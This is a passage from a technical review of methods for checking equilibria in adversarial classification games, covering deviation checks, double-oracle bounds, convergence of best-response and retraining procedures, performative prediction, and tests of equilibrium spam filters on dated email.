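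With $\alpha = 0.01$, the payoff rises from 1.16 to 9, so even a slightly larger shift would have raised it. The formula also gives the reported shift a payoff of 0.024, not 0.0175. Both reported numbers fit $\alpha = 0.03$ much better. With that value, a shift of 1.16 has a payoff of exactly 0.0175 and is a local peak, so small changes in either direction lower the payoff. Perhaps the table has the wrong label or the program used a different constant. The discrepancy makes little difference to the verdict, because at $\alpha = 0.03$ a shift of 9 still has a payoff of about 0.38.

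The row for $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$ also fails, and here the label is not in doubt. The reported gain of 0.0217 matches a local peak in the recalculated payoff at a shift of about 1.65. The payoff then dips to 0.019 at around 3.3 and climbs to about 0.17 at 7.5, eight times the reported gain. The dip is shallow, but a search that moves in small steps and accepts only improvements won't cross it.

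Liu and Chawla claim that their algorithm always finds the equilibrium, but in these rows it seems to have found only the nearest local maximum. The error also makes the learner look more effective than it is. For $\alpha = 0.01$, about 3% of bad items get through at the reported point, but nearly all of them do at the point that is better for the adversary.

In the same game, a Nash-style check can wrongly reject a point because it doesn't let the learner reply. For the shift of 9 with $\alpha = 0.01$, if the threshold is held at 5.5, the adversary seems to gain by shifting only 8.1, which reduces its penalty and raises its payoff from 0.785 to 0.800. But the learner would respond to a shift of 8.1 by raising the threshold to about 8.7, which would cut the adversary's payoff to 0.41.

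### Bounding the gain that remains

A search for better moves is more useful if it also gives an upper bound on how much the adversary could gain from moves the search missed. The double-oracle method gives such a bound for zero-sum games if the program can compute exact best responses. It starts with a few moves for each player and solves that small game, usually with mixed strategies, in which players choose among their moves at random. It then finds each player's best response in the full game to the other's mixed strategy, adds those two moves to the small game, and solves it again.

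Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, extended the method to games with infinitely many moves. Suppose the first player wants a high payoff and the second wants a low one. The first player's best response to the second's current strategy earns $\overline{v}$. The second player can hold the payoff to that amount by keeping the same strategy, so the value of the full game is at most $\overline{v}$. The second player's best response gives a lower bound, $\underline{v}$, in the same way. Adam and colleagues proved that the current strategies form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with $\varepsilon = \overline{v} - \underline{v}$. They also proved that this gap falls below any positive target after finitely many rounds if the payoff function is continuous and the sets of moves are closed and bounded.

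One of their test games is small enough to follow by hand. The players choose $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, and the first player receives

$$u(x,y) = 5xy - 2x^2 - 2xy^2 - y.$$

At the equilibrium, the first player chooses 0.2, the second mixes between 1 and −1, and the value is −0.48. Starting the method from $x = 0$ and $y = 0$ gives these rounds:

| Round | Value of the small game | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
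|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.833 | −0.219 | 1.615 |
| 4 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.480 | 0.070 |

The value in round 3 is closer to the true value than in round 4, but the first player's round 3 strategy is very poor. The second player can push the payoff down to −1.833 by choosing $y = -1$, a move not yet in the small game. A researcher who looked only at the value would have stopped a round too early. The table also shows the gap growing before it shrinks, as Adam and colleagues warned it can.

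Most classification games aren't zero-sum. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) covers continuous games outside the zero-sum case. The algorithm needs a different stopping rule there, but when it stops, the result is again an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. The continuity requirement is harder to meet. If the adversary chooses a single point, its payoff drops suddenly at the classifier's boundary, and an exact equilibrium may not exist.

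In the master's thesis *Using Double Oracle Algorithm for Classification of Adversarial Actions*, Šilhavý (2019) tested the method on games in which the adversary picks a point worth between 0 and 10 and collects its value if the point passes. The learner mixes classifiers and may block at most 1% of legitimate points on average. Šilhavý could compute the game's exact value separately. Blocking a location with no legitimate point doesn't count towards the 1% limit, so only the locations of the legitimate points matter, and a small linear program covers those. The resulting defence is useless in practice because it memorises the data, but the exact value can be used to check the method's results.

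In one game with a single feature, the exact value was 1.396, but the double-oracle run stopped at 1.052. No learner can hold the adversary below the value of the game, so the adversary's search must have failed. The numerical optimiser had missed the adversary's best remaining point, which lay in a gap about 0.00001 wide between two blocked regions. When Šilhavý had the optimiser also try the locations of the legitimate points, the run reached 1.396, and it took 41 rounds instead of 169.

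Weak learners cause errors in the other direction. In a two-feature game with an exact value of 2.003, decision trees limited to one split ended at 2.928, while trees with four levels of splits reached 2.003. The order in which the players added best responses also mattered. When Šilhavý had them take turns in another two-feature game, the run stopped after 8 rounds at 5.0. When they added responses simultaneously, it took 104 rounds and ended at the exact value, 0.921. Computing time grew so quickly that the thesis puts the practical limit at three features.

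For larger games, researchers replace the exact best response with one that a program learns by trial and error. The bounds are then no longer guaranteed, because if the program misses the adversary's best reply, the adversary's side of the interval is too low and the true value may lie outside it. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, train a detector for false traffic reports in navigation apps this way. They describe the equilibrium detector as keeping total travel time within a worst-case bound. An exact equilibrium would do that, but their learned attackers are only approximate best responses, so the worst attack they found may not be the worst there is. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) also limits the number of rounds to save time, and describes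 this as common practice. Researchers can still report the last gap from a capped run, but there is no reason to expect it to be small.

In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026), attackers choose from a short list of fixed strategies, so a program can try every one. Only the defenders' best response is learned, so only their search is approximate. The method cut the expected number of captured flags from 1 to 0 on a small grid and from 2 to 0 on a map with 200 locations. No defence can do better than zero, so the approximate search did no harm in these cases. The result covers only the attacker strategies on the list.

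### More resources should never hurt the adversary

When researchers can't compute exact best responses, they can still check whether an attack behaves as a competent one would. An adversary with a larger budget can still make every move it could make before, so its best payoff against a fixed classifier can't fall. If the simulated payoff falls as the budget grows, the search has missed a better attack. Timbers and colleagues describe a poker case where the rule-of-thumb method sometimes won more when it could only fold or call than when it could also make large bets.

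Costs allow a sharper version of this test. When $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.01 in Liu and Chawla's game, the adversary can keep its old shift of 9 and lose only the added cost of 0.2025, so its best payoff can't fall by more than that. But the reported payoff falls by 0.97. Anyone with a table of results can run this check, without searching for new attacks, by trying each row's move in all the other rows. The check is valid only if the learner replies to the move in the same way in both rows, as it does here. If the learner moves first and prepares for lower disguise costs, it may stop relying on a feature, which can leave the adversary worse off than before the costs fell.

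The most thorough list of such tests comes from research on image classifiers, where an adversary makes small changes to a picture. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) because other researchers had quickly broken most published defences. They advise checking that the adversary succeeds more often as the permitted change grows, and that the classifier's accuracy falls to the level of guessing when the changes are very large. Random noise should do worse than a deliberate attack. Doubling the number of search steps should make no difference; if it does, the original search stopped too soon.

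*Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) gives an example of a passed test. The classifier got 48.7% of images right under an attack with 5 search steps, 43.7% with 10, 42.7% with 50 and 42.3% with 200. Stopping at 5 steps would have overstated accuracy by more than six percentage points, but going from 50 to 200 lowered it by only 0.4 points. Doubling the permitted change to the images cut accuracy by more than 25%, and doubling it again defeated the classifier completely. *RobustBlack* (2024) used a similar test on attacks without access to the classifier's internals. These attacks did poorly against a network trained to resist manipulation, and the two best ones still did poorly with four times the computation. The researchers concluded that limited computation had not been the reason.

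That conclusion is reasonable for those two attacks, but a different kind of attack might still succeed. More computation doesn't help a search that is stuck. In Liu and Chawla's game with $\alpha = 0.05$, a search that accepts only small improvements would get stuck at a shift of 1.65, however many steps it took. It would pass the doubling test with only an eighth of the available payoff. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend starting from random positions and using attacks that work in different ways, since several nearly identical ones add little.

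A mathematical proof can supply the missing upper bound. For some networks, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the decision on a given item. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they are available, but note that each proof covers only the items checked, and that verifying even a modest network is often too much work.

They also suggest trying a new attack on a classifier known to be weak, where it ought to succeed. This catches broken code, but an easy target may not have the features that trap a search. When shifting carried no penalty ($\alpha = 0$), Liu and Chawla's algorithm found a shift that got almost every bad item through. Once there was a penalty, the search could get stuck on local peaks.

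## Testing whether learner and adversary settle on an equilibrium

A deviation check tests a pair of strategies. Most simulations find this pair by letting the players react to each other until their strategies barely change, and what a convergence check can show depends on the procedure by which the players react.

The simplest procedure is alternating best responses, in which each player treats the other's last move as final. The learner trains a classifier on the original data, the adversary computes its best transformation against that classifier, the learner trains the best classifier for the transformed data, and so on.

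In gradient play, each player works out which small change to its own move would raise its payoff fastest and takes a short step in that direction, instead of computing a full best response. Both players then recalculate and step again.

Retraining on shifted data is closest to what a bank or an email provider does. The learner deploys a classifier, collects the data that arrive while it is in use, then trains and deploys a new classifier on those data. If the adversary responds fully between deployments, this amounts to alternating best responses, except that the learner doesn't need to know the adversary's payoff.

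### A cycle with two actions each

Suppose a filter has time to scan either the text or the images of a message, and a spammer can put an advert in either place. If the advert is in the part the filter doesn't scan, the spammer gains 1 and the filter loses 1. Otherwise both get 0. The filter starts by scanning text.

| Who moves | Advert is in | Filter scans | Spammer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
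| Spammer | images | text | 1 |
| Filter | images | images | 0 |
| Spammer | text | images | 1 |
| Filter | text | text | 0 |

After the fourth move, the filter is scanning text again, and the cycle repeats forever. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability, which gives the spammer an average payoff of 0.5.

Whether this play seems to settle depends on what the researcher records. The players never stop switching options, but their average play settles at the equilibrium because each uses both options equally often over a full cycle. The spammer's payoff just after its own move is always 1. A program that stops when this payoff no longer rises would stop after the second attack and report a payoff of 1. This is twice the equilibrium value, and the filter could reduce it to 0 with one move.

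The averages match the equilibrium here only because the example is symmetrical. If an advert in an image were worth 2, best responses would follow the same cycle and the averages would still be half and half, but the filter would scan images two-thirds of the time at the new equilibrium. Against a filter that scans them only half the time, a spammer who always uses images earns 1 instead of the equilibrium value of 2/3.

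Other procedures have more reliable averages. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the other's past moves, and in zero-sum games with finitely many actions these averages approach an equilibrium. No-regret methods, which in the long run do about as well as the best single action chosen with hindsight, have a similar guarantee. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which two players using a standard no-regret method kept cycling. With such methods, the average is the result to report, because the last move may be far from it.

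*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (Farokhi, 2019) builds a kind of averaging into the players' moves. In round $k$, each player moves only a fraction $\omega/k$ of the way towards its best response, where $\omega$ is between 0 and 1. In a hypothetical example using health records, people with heart disease forge medical documents to pass a life insurance test. The classifier missed 20% of them when nobody forged anything, and 97.6% when they forged documents and it had been trained without accounting for forgery. At the reported equilibrium, it missed 63%.

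Farokhi infers convergence from the two payoffs always adding up to the same number. That can't be enough when players make full best responses, because the payoffs in the text-and-image game always add up to zero and play there doesn't converge. The shrinking steps matter, but because of them a small last step isn't evidence of convergence. With $\omega = 0.5$, each player in round 500 moves a thousandth of the way to its best response, however far away that is. The remaining distance to the best response would be a better measure.

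### The same game under two procedures

Play can fail to settle because of the procedure, even in a game with a single equilibrium. Suppose the learner chooses a number $w$, the adversary chooses a number $x$, and they try to minimise the costs

$$C_L = wx + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho_L w^2, \qquad C_A = -wx + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho_A x^2.$$

The squared terms are regularisers, which penalise extreme moves. For any positive $\rho_L$ and $\rho_A$, the only equilibrium is $w = x = 0$. The learner's best response is $w = -x/\rho_L$ and the adversary's is $x = w/\rho_A$, so one round of alternating best responses changes $x$ into

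$$-\frac{x}{\rho_L\,\rho_A}.$$

If the product $\rho_L\rho_A$ is above 1, $x$ shrinks towards the equilibrium. If the product is exactly 1, $x$ keeps changing sign forever. If the product is below 1, $x$ grows until it reaches the limit the program allows. With both penalties at 0.5, $x$ quadruples every round.

In that last game, gradient play with a step size of 0.1 converges, bringing the players about 4.5% closer to the equilibrium with each step. With a step size of 1, they move away from it.

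Without penalties, ordinary gradient play always spirals outwards. At a step size of 0.5, each round takes the players 12% farther from the equilibrium. An extragradient method takes a trial step, calculates the slopes there, and uses those slopes to move from the original position. With the same step size, this method brings the players 10% closer each round.

### Restarting two solvers on 400 emails

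Brückner and colleagues ran the most careful convergence check among these classification games. Their learner chooses the weights of a linear spam filter, and their adversary changes the training emails at a cost that grows with the square of the change. As in the small example, $\rho_L$ penalises large weights and $\rho_A$ penalises large changes to the emails. If all emails count equally, they prove that the logistic regression version of the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium whenever

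$$\rho_L\,\rho_A \ge 1.$$

For their version of the support vector machine, the product must exceed 1, so in practice a learner facing an adversary who can change emails a lot has to keep its weights small. The proof also requires both players' loss functions to have the same curvature, which Brückner and colleagues call a crucial restriction. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a game that violates it may still have only one equilibrium.

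An earlier uniqueness theorem, which Brückner and Scheffer published in 2009, had a flawed proof. Christian Kanzow, a mathematician who became a co-author of the 2012 paper, found the flaw. The proof concerns a matrix that records how each player's slope changes when either player moves. If this matrix is positive definite everywhere (meaning that $v^\top M v > 0$ for every non-zero vector $v$), the equilibrium is unique. The 2009 proof split the matrix into two parts, showed that the eigenvalues of each part had positive real parts, and assumed that this carried over to their sum. A small example shows why it need not:

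$$\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&4\\4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices on the left have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 6 and −2. The proof had another gap, because a nonsymmetric matrix can have positive eigenvalues without being positive definite. The first matrix above is an example, since its quadratic form equals −2 at $v = (1, -1)$.

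Brückner and colleagues used two solvers in the experiment. One is an extragradient method. The other adds up how much each player could reduce its loss by changing only its own move, a sum that is zero only at an equilibrium. It then moves both players part of the way towards their best responses, choosing a step length that lowers the sum, so in effect it repeats a deviation check at every step. Both solvers stop when the squared change from one round to the next is at most $10^{-14}$. A run counts as a failure if a solver shortens its step 30 times without finding an acceptable length.

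They tried four values of $\rho_A$ from 1 to 64 and six values of $\rho_L$ for each. For every combination they drew 400 emails at random, ran both solvers from different random starting points, and measured the distance between the resulting classifiers. They did this ten times.

| Uniqueness condition | What the runs did |
|---|---|
| Satisfied, with a product of 2 or exactly 1 | All reached the same equilibrium |
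| Violated by a factor of up to 4 | All reached the same equilibrium |
| Violated by a factor of 8 or 16 | Some did not converge or headed for different equilibria |

The factors in the last row come from the paper's text, but the plot's legend gives products of 1/16 and 1/64, which would be violations by factors of 16 and 64. So it is unclear how large a violation must be before problems start.

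When the condition held, the two solvers' classifiers differed by no more than numerical error, while ordinary logistic regression was between 0.01 and 2 away from the equilibrium. So the solvers didn't agree just because every method finds much the same classifier on this problem. Two solvers built on different principles are also less likely to share a fault than two runs of one solver.

For games outside the condition, though, the evidence is weaker than ten restarts suggests. Each repetition drew new emails, which created a new game, and each game was run from only two starting points. If 5% of starting points led to a second equilibrium, the two runs would still agree in all ten games about 37% of the time. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that when the condition is mildly violated, a second equilibrium may exist but be unlikely to turn up.

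### When the equilibrium has to be random

Some games have no equilibrium in which the learner uses a fixed classifier, so a solver restricted to fixed classifiers cannot settle on one. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) found this for a broad class of detection games in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. Their attacker picks an attack with a known reward and incurs a fixed penalty if the defender detects it, but keeps the reward either way. For example, malware in an app store earns money before the store removes it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus a penalty for false alarms.

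Suppose the possible attacks are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the attacker, who loses 4 if detected. Half of all users are attackers. The rest are normal and look like the three attacks 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, respectively. The defender sets a threshold, flags everything at or above it, and loses 8 for each false alarm.

If the defender flags nothing, the attacker picks 3. The defender then flags 3, so the attacker drops to 2. The defender flags 2 and 3, so the attacker drops to 1. Flagging 1 as well would cause too many false alarms, so the defender goes back to flagging nothing, and the cycle repeats.

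In equilibrium, both players randomise:

| Reward of the attack | Share of normal users who look like it | How often the attacker picks it | How often the defender flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | never |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 50% |

Each attack now earns the attacker exactly 1 on average, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one over another. For each extra unit of reward, the chance of detection rises by 0.25, which is the extra reward divided by the penalty for detection. Attacks 2 and 3 appear in the ratio 3 to 1, the same as among normal users, which makes the defender indifferent between flagging them and letting them pass.

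Dritsoula and colleagues prove that these patterns hold generally. The defender randomizes over thresholds on the attacker's reward, with probabilities mostly proportional to how fast the reward rises. The attacker essentially copies normal behaviour, but only over the most rewarding part of the range. They also show that the game, though not zero-sum, is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game, and they give an efficient algorithm for computing all its equilibria without simulated play.

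Averaging the moves in the cycle would not have produced this equilibrium. Over a full cycle, the defender flags attack 2 a third of the time and attack 3 two-thirds of the time, and an attacker facing that mixture would do best to choose attack 1 every time.

This also affects how to interpret recorded data. In the threshold example with the score of 10, a rational adversary produced a spike at the boundary, but in this game a rational attacker spreads its attacks out and partly imitates ordinary users.

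### A linear classifier that keeps changing its mind

Alternating play can also fail to reach an equilibrium that requires no randomness. In the game that Balcan and colleagues study, the learner trains a linear support vector machine and the adversary can shift every feature of every item by a limited amount. Each feature has an average of $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if the limit on the shift is at least $\mu$, because the adversary can then cancel or reverse the difference between the classes.

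In one of their experiments, Balcan and colleagues use $\mu = 0.01$ and limit the adversary's shifts to 0.02. With these values, the learner starts by giving the feature a positive weight. The adversary then moves the feature's class averages from 0.01 and −0.01 to −0.01 and 0.01. This reverses the feature's relationship to the classes, so the learner gives it a negative weight. The adversary responds by shifting the original data in the opposite direction, to 0.03 and −0.03, and the weight becomes positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough such features and strong enough regularisation, the classifier never converges.

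At the equilibrium, the adversary shifts this feature by 0.01, which is less than it could. Both class averages are then zero, so the learner ignores the feature. The adversary would then get the same payoff from any other shift, but a different shift could lead the learner to use the feature again. A solver that returns an arbitrary best response therefore may not find the equilibrium. In the alternating procedure, the adversary does not shift features with zero weight, so play that started at the equilibrium classifier would move away from it.

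Balcan and colleagues compared this alternating procedure with one in which the learner takes the adversary's worst shift into account while it trains. Their synthetic data had one feature that predicted the label correctly 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak, non-robust ones. The alternating procedure's weights kept fluctuating. Its classifier got every unaltered test item right, but the permitted shift could push any of those items across the boundary. The learner that anticipated the shift got 70% right, with or without the attack. Tests on unaltered data alone would therefore have favored the alternating procedure, even though its classifier failed completely under attack.

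The pattern was similar with handwritten zeros and ones. After ten rounds, with shifts of up to a quarter of the brightness range, accuracy under attack was about 80% for the anticipating learner and 20% for the alternating one. The alternating learner's weights changed by about 0.3 per round, almost three times as much as the anticipating learner's.

More thorough training made the alternating procedure worse. When the learner took one gradient step per round, the two methods did about equally well. With two steps, the alternating method's accuracy under attack fell by 10%, and with three steps it fell by almost 20%. This fits the small example with $w$ and $x$, where short steps reached the equilibrium and full best responses didn't. A program can therefore appear to converge because its players don't fully optimize their responses, and stop converging when someone improves the solver.

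### Retraining on data that respond

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data, as when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest and so makes default more likely. A classifier is stable if retraining on the data that result from its use returns the same classifier. When the data come from an adversary who plays a best response, a stable classifier and that response form a Nash equilibrium.

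Their theorem uses three constants. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution moves when the classifier's parameters change by one unit. The constant $\gamma$ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes. If two classifiers are a distance $d$ apart, one round of retraining leaves them at most $qd$ apart, where

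$$q = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}.$$

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, then $q$ is below 1 and retraining converges to a single stable classifier from any starting point. Outside these conditions, retraining can fail to converge. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) still describes the standard convergence results as requiring the data's sensitivity to be small relative to the curvature of the loss.

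Convergence is complete only after infinitely many rounds. In practice, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, researchers stop when the updates to the weights fall below a threshold. How much this tells them depends on $q$. If the last update had size $s$, the remaining distance to the stable classifier is at most

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,s.$$

For $q = 0.5$ this is at most as large as the last update, but for $q = 0.99$ it can be 99 times as large.

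Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example in which retraining never settles. The learner predicts a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5, and 1 if it is lower. Retraining produces the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The loss is 1, the maximum, in every round, so the loss curve is flat even though the predictions keep alternating. The learner never predicts 0.5, which is the average of its predictions and would give the lowest possible loss, 0.25.

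This example has no stable prediction because the data jump when the prediction crosses 0.5. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), such jumps are common in practice and make convergence hard to prove. Recent work therefore looks for stable mixtures, in which the learner switches between models at random. In the example, the learner could predict 0.5 half the time and 0.499 the other half. Its average loss would be about 0.2505, and no single prediction could have a loss below 0.25 on the combined data.

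*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes an earlier proof that common methods such as online gradient descent, which updates the model a little at a time, reach an approximately stable mixture. With these methods, the number of models the learner must deploy grows polynomially as the tolerance shrinks. The paper proves directly from the minimax theorem that stable mixtures exist, and studies how to reach one with fewer deployments. Fewer deployments matter to a bank because each one means making real lending decisions with a model that may be poor.

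### Stable is different from optimal

A stable classifier is the best one for the data it produces, but another classifier might produce data that are easier to classify. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, the forecast for heads is $0.5 + \theta X$, and the true chance of heads is $0.5 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. Their formulas for the two solutions are

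$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, the stable forecast for $X = 1$ is 75%, and heads then come up exactly 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%. Heads then come up only 77% of the time, but the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable and lowers the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

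In a classification game, the optimal classifier is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the learner as leader. Retraining is meant to find the stable classifier instead, so even a run that has fully converged may not have found the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are close if the data aren't very sensitive to the classifier (small $\varepsilon$) and the loss is strongly curved (large $\gamma$). They are at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L_z$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the data.

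They test retraining in the simulator that runs on the Give Me Some Credit records. The bank uses logistic regression, and simulated applicants change some of their features, such as the number of open credit lines. Other features, such as age, stay fixed. Applicants want a lower predicted risk and pay a cost that grows with the square of the change, so the best response is

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\theta,$$

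where $\theta$ contains the classifier's weights on the changeable features. A larger $\varepsilon$ means cheaper changes and more sensitive data. Perdomo and colleagues ran full retraining and a version with single gradient steps at several values of $\varepsilon$, and marked the round in which successive classifiers became numerically identical. This is a strict test of whether the last move has settled.

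Convergence is unusually easy with these applicants, however, because they all move by the same amount, including those the bank would have accepted anyway. Applicants who respond as in the model of Hardt and colleagues move only if moving gets them accepted and is worthwhile. If the bank tightens its rule slightly, someone who had moved to the boundary may go back to where they started. With a finite set of records, such jumps mean that no value of $\varepsilon$ satisfies the theorem's condition. Convergence in the credit simulator is therefore weak evidence about games with an accept-or-reject payoff.

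*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant of the same credit task and records the classifier's loss twice per round, once after retraining and again after the applicants have reacted. In the example with the predictions 1 and 0, the loss falls to 0 each time the learner retrains and returns to 1 each time the outcome reacts. Recording the loss only once per round would hide these swings.

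### Two schedules, two equilibria

A simulation's update schedule can also determine where play ends. Zrnic and colleagues argue that the slower player in effect leads. In each period of their model, the slower player updates once and the faster one updates many times. They prove that when agents use no-regret methods, play converges to the Stackelberg equilibrium led by the slower player, provided the difference in speed is large enough and some regularity conditions hold.

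Two programs with identical payoffs can converge on different points because one retrains the classifier more often. Neither program has failed, and the difference doesn't mean that the game has several Nash equilibria. Restarts are comparable only if they use the same retraining schedule.

Zrnic and colleagues also cite a real example from a study of ride-hailing drivers who sometimes all logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then returned. Logging off was not a best response to the fares at the time, so the drivers were acting as leaders and the algorithm was following them.

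### A stopping rule that stops too early

*Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries* (Chivukula, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a Nash equilibrium between an image classifier and an adversary that moves first. The adversary compresses images of one kind, such as the digit 3, into a short list of numbers. It then searches for small changes to these numbers that make the classifier label the images as something else, such as an 8. Its payoff is the classifier's error minus the size of the change. Between attacks, the classifier retrains on the altered images.

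The paper gives two incompatible rules for ending the game. In the text, play continues as long as the adversary's payoff rises, and the game is taken to have reached equilibrium when the payoff falls. In the pseudocode, play ends when the latest search has raised the payoff and the error is above 15%, but if the payoff falls, the classifier retrains and play continues. The pseudocode also exits before the retraining step, so the classifier is not retrained after the last attack.

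When the game ends under the pseudocode's rule, the adversary has found an attack that does enough damage, but it may still have better attacks available, since its last search had just found an improvement. The classifier could probably improve too. When the adversary made 3s look like 8s, the original classifier's error rose from 1.5% to 54.7%, while a classifier retrained on altered images had an error of 5.1%. This comparison starts from the original classifier rather than the last one in play, so it isn't an exact deviation check, but it suggests that retraining can help the learner a great deal.

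The rule in the text would not be enough to show an equilibrium either, because in the text-and-image game the spammer's payoff stops rising at once while the filter can still gain by switching. Chivukula and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse the convergence of the adversary's cost and not the classifier's. They also write that the stopping thresholds determine how much the attack raises the error, whereas at an equilibrium the players' payoffs would determine this.

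Their evidence that retraining helps against these attacks doesn't depend on whether the result is an equilibrium. To support calling it one, they could retrain the final classifier on the last attack, run the adversary's search again, and report how much each player gained.

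## Comparing simulated shifts with recorded ones

Convergence and deviation checks compare a simulation with its own game. To test whether the game resembles real spamming, researchers need dated email so they can train a classifier on older messages and test it on later ones. Brückner and colleagues used four such collections: mail from an email service provider (ESP), mailing lists combined with spam from a spam trap, a set consisting largely of the researchers' own mail, and the public TREC 2007 test set.

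### Two classifiers and two kinds of email

Real spammers may not play an equilibrium, so the experiments included a semi-synthetic test that controlled the adversary's behavior. The learner received 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages and trained either an ordinary classifier, which ignores the adversary, or the equilibrium classifier. The adversary received a separate sample of the same size and either left it unchanged or applied the equilibrium transformation. Each of the four pairings was run 100 times on each collection.

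The scores are F-measures, $F = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of blocked messages that are spam and $R$ is the share of spam that the filter blocks. A perfect filter scores 1. These are the averages for logistic regression:

| Collection | Ordinary classifier, unchanged mail | Ordinary classifier, transformed mail | Equilibrium classifier, unchanged mail | Equilibrium classifier, transformed mail | Break-even share of transformed mail |
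|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESP | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 | 72% |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 | 14% |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 | 65% |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 | 14% |

On the ESP mail, the transformation lowers the ordinary classifier's score by 0.045 and doesn't change the equilibrium classifier's. But the equilibrium classifier starts 0.033 behind and is only 0.013 ahead under attack. The last column is calculated from the other four. If the adversary transforms its mail in a share $p$ of all periods and does nothing in the rest, the equilibrium classifier has the better average on the ESP mail only when $0.013p > 0.033(1-p)$, that is, when $p$ exceeds about 72%. On the mailing lists, the threshold is 14%. So whether it is worth preparing for a rational spammer depends on how often one appears, which this test can't measure.

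The test also favours the equilibrium classifier because it uses exactly the adversary that classifier was designed for, with the same payoff and the same penalty for changing an email. The classifier's steady score shows that an equilibrium computed from one sample of mail carries over to another. However, the attack is a best response to the equilibrium classifier. A spammer who knew the filter was ordinary would have computed a different attack, so 0.912 isn't the ordinary filter's worst case.

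### Mail that arrived later

To test classifiers against real spammers, Brückner and colleagues trained 20 versions of each on old mail. They split the later mail in each of four collections into 20 consecutive blocks and scored every classifier on each block, which gave 80 comparisons between any two methods. The equilibrium version of logistic regression did significantly better than the ordinary one in 59 of them and significantly worse in 5. For the support vector machine, the counts were 65 and 2.

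They also tested a worst-case classifier, which assumes that the spammer deletes up to 25 words from each spam message to do the most damage. It did worse than the ordinary support vector machine in 30 comparisons and better in 20, and did worse than the equilibrium version in 57 and better in 3. This fits their view that zero-sum models are too pessimistic, although the worst-case model also differs in allowing only deletions.

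The methods performed almost equally on TREC 2007. That collection covers only about three months, from April to July 2007, while the others span about three to seven years. Brückner and colleagues believe that its old and new messages follow almost the same distribution, so there was little change for the equilibrium classifier to handle.

These results could come from spammers who never thought about filters, so they don't establish that real spammers behaved like the modelled one wherever they had time to. Suppose an ordinary filter blocks any message containing "pills", and a more cautious filter blocks any message with at least two of the words "pills", "discount", "order", "shipping" and "guarantee". The second filter still works if a spammer writes "p1lls" to get past the first, or stops selling pills and starts selling watches. A classifier that prepares for an adversary tends to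 spread its weight over many words, which helps against nearly any change in which some of the old words remain.

The effect of sample size is a further reason for doubt. On the ESP mail, the equilibrium classifiers had their largest advantage with small and medium training sets, and it shrank as Brückner and colleagues increased the training set to 3,200 emails. More old mail should do little to protect an ordinary filter from tricks that spammers invent later, but it does help against overfitting, the tendency to mistake accidents of a small sample for patterns. Part of the equilibrium classifiers' advantage therefore probably came from less overfitting.

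### A cost that the data didn't reveal

A closer test would check whether spammers made the particular changes that the equilibrium predicts. The test needs a value for the adversary's cost parameter, $\rho_A$, because a rational spammer rewrites more when the game penalizes changes less.

To estimate the parameter from data, Brückner and colleagues trained on samples of the 2,000 oldest emails and tuned on samples of the next 2,000, reasoning that spammers would have changed their mail between the two. This method gave good estimates of the learner's parameter, $\rho_L$, but not of the adversary's, $\rho_A$, because changing $\rho_A$ had almost no effect on the F-measure for the held-out mail. They concluded that even the newest training mail was too different from the test mail, and fixed $\rho_A$ at 8 for logistic regression and 2 for the support vector machine.

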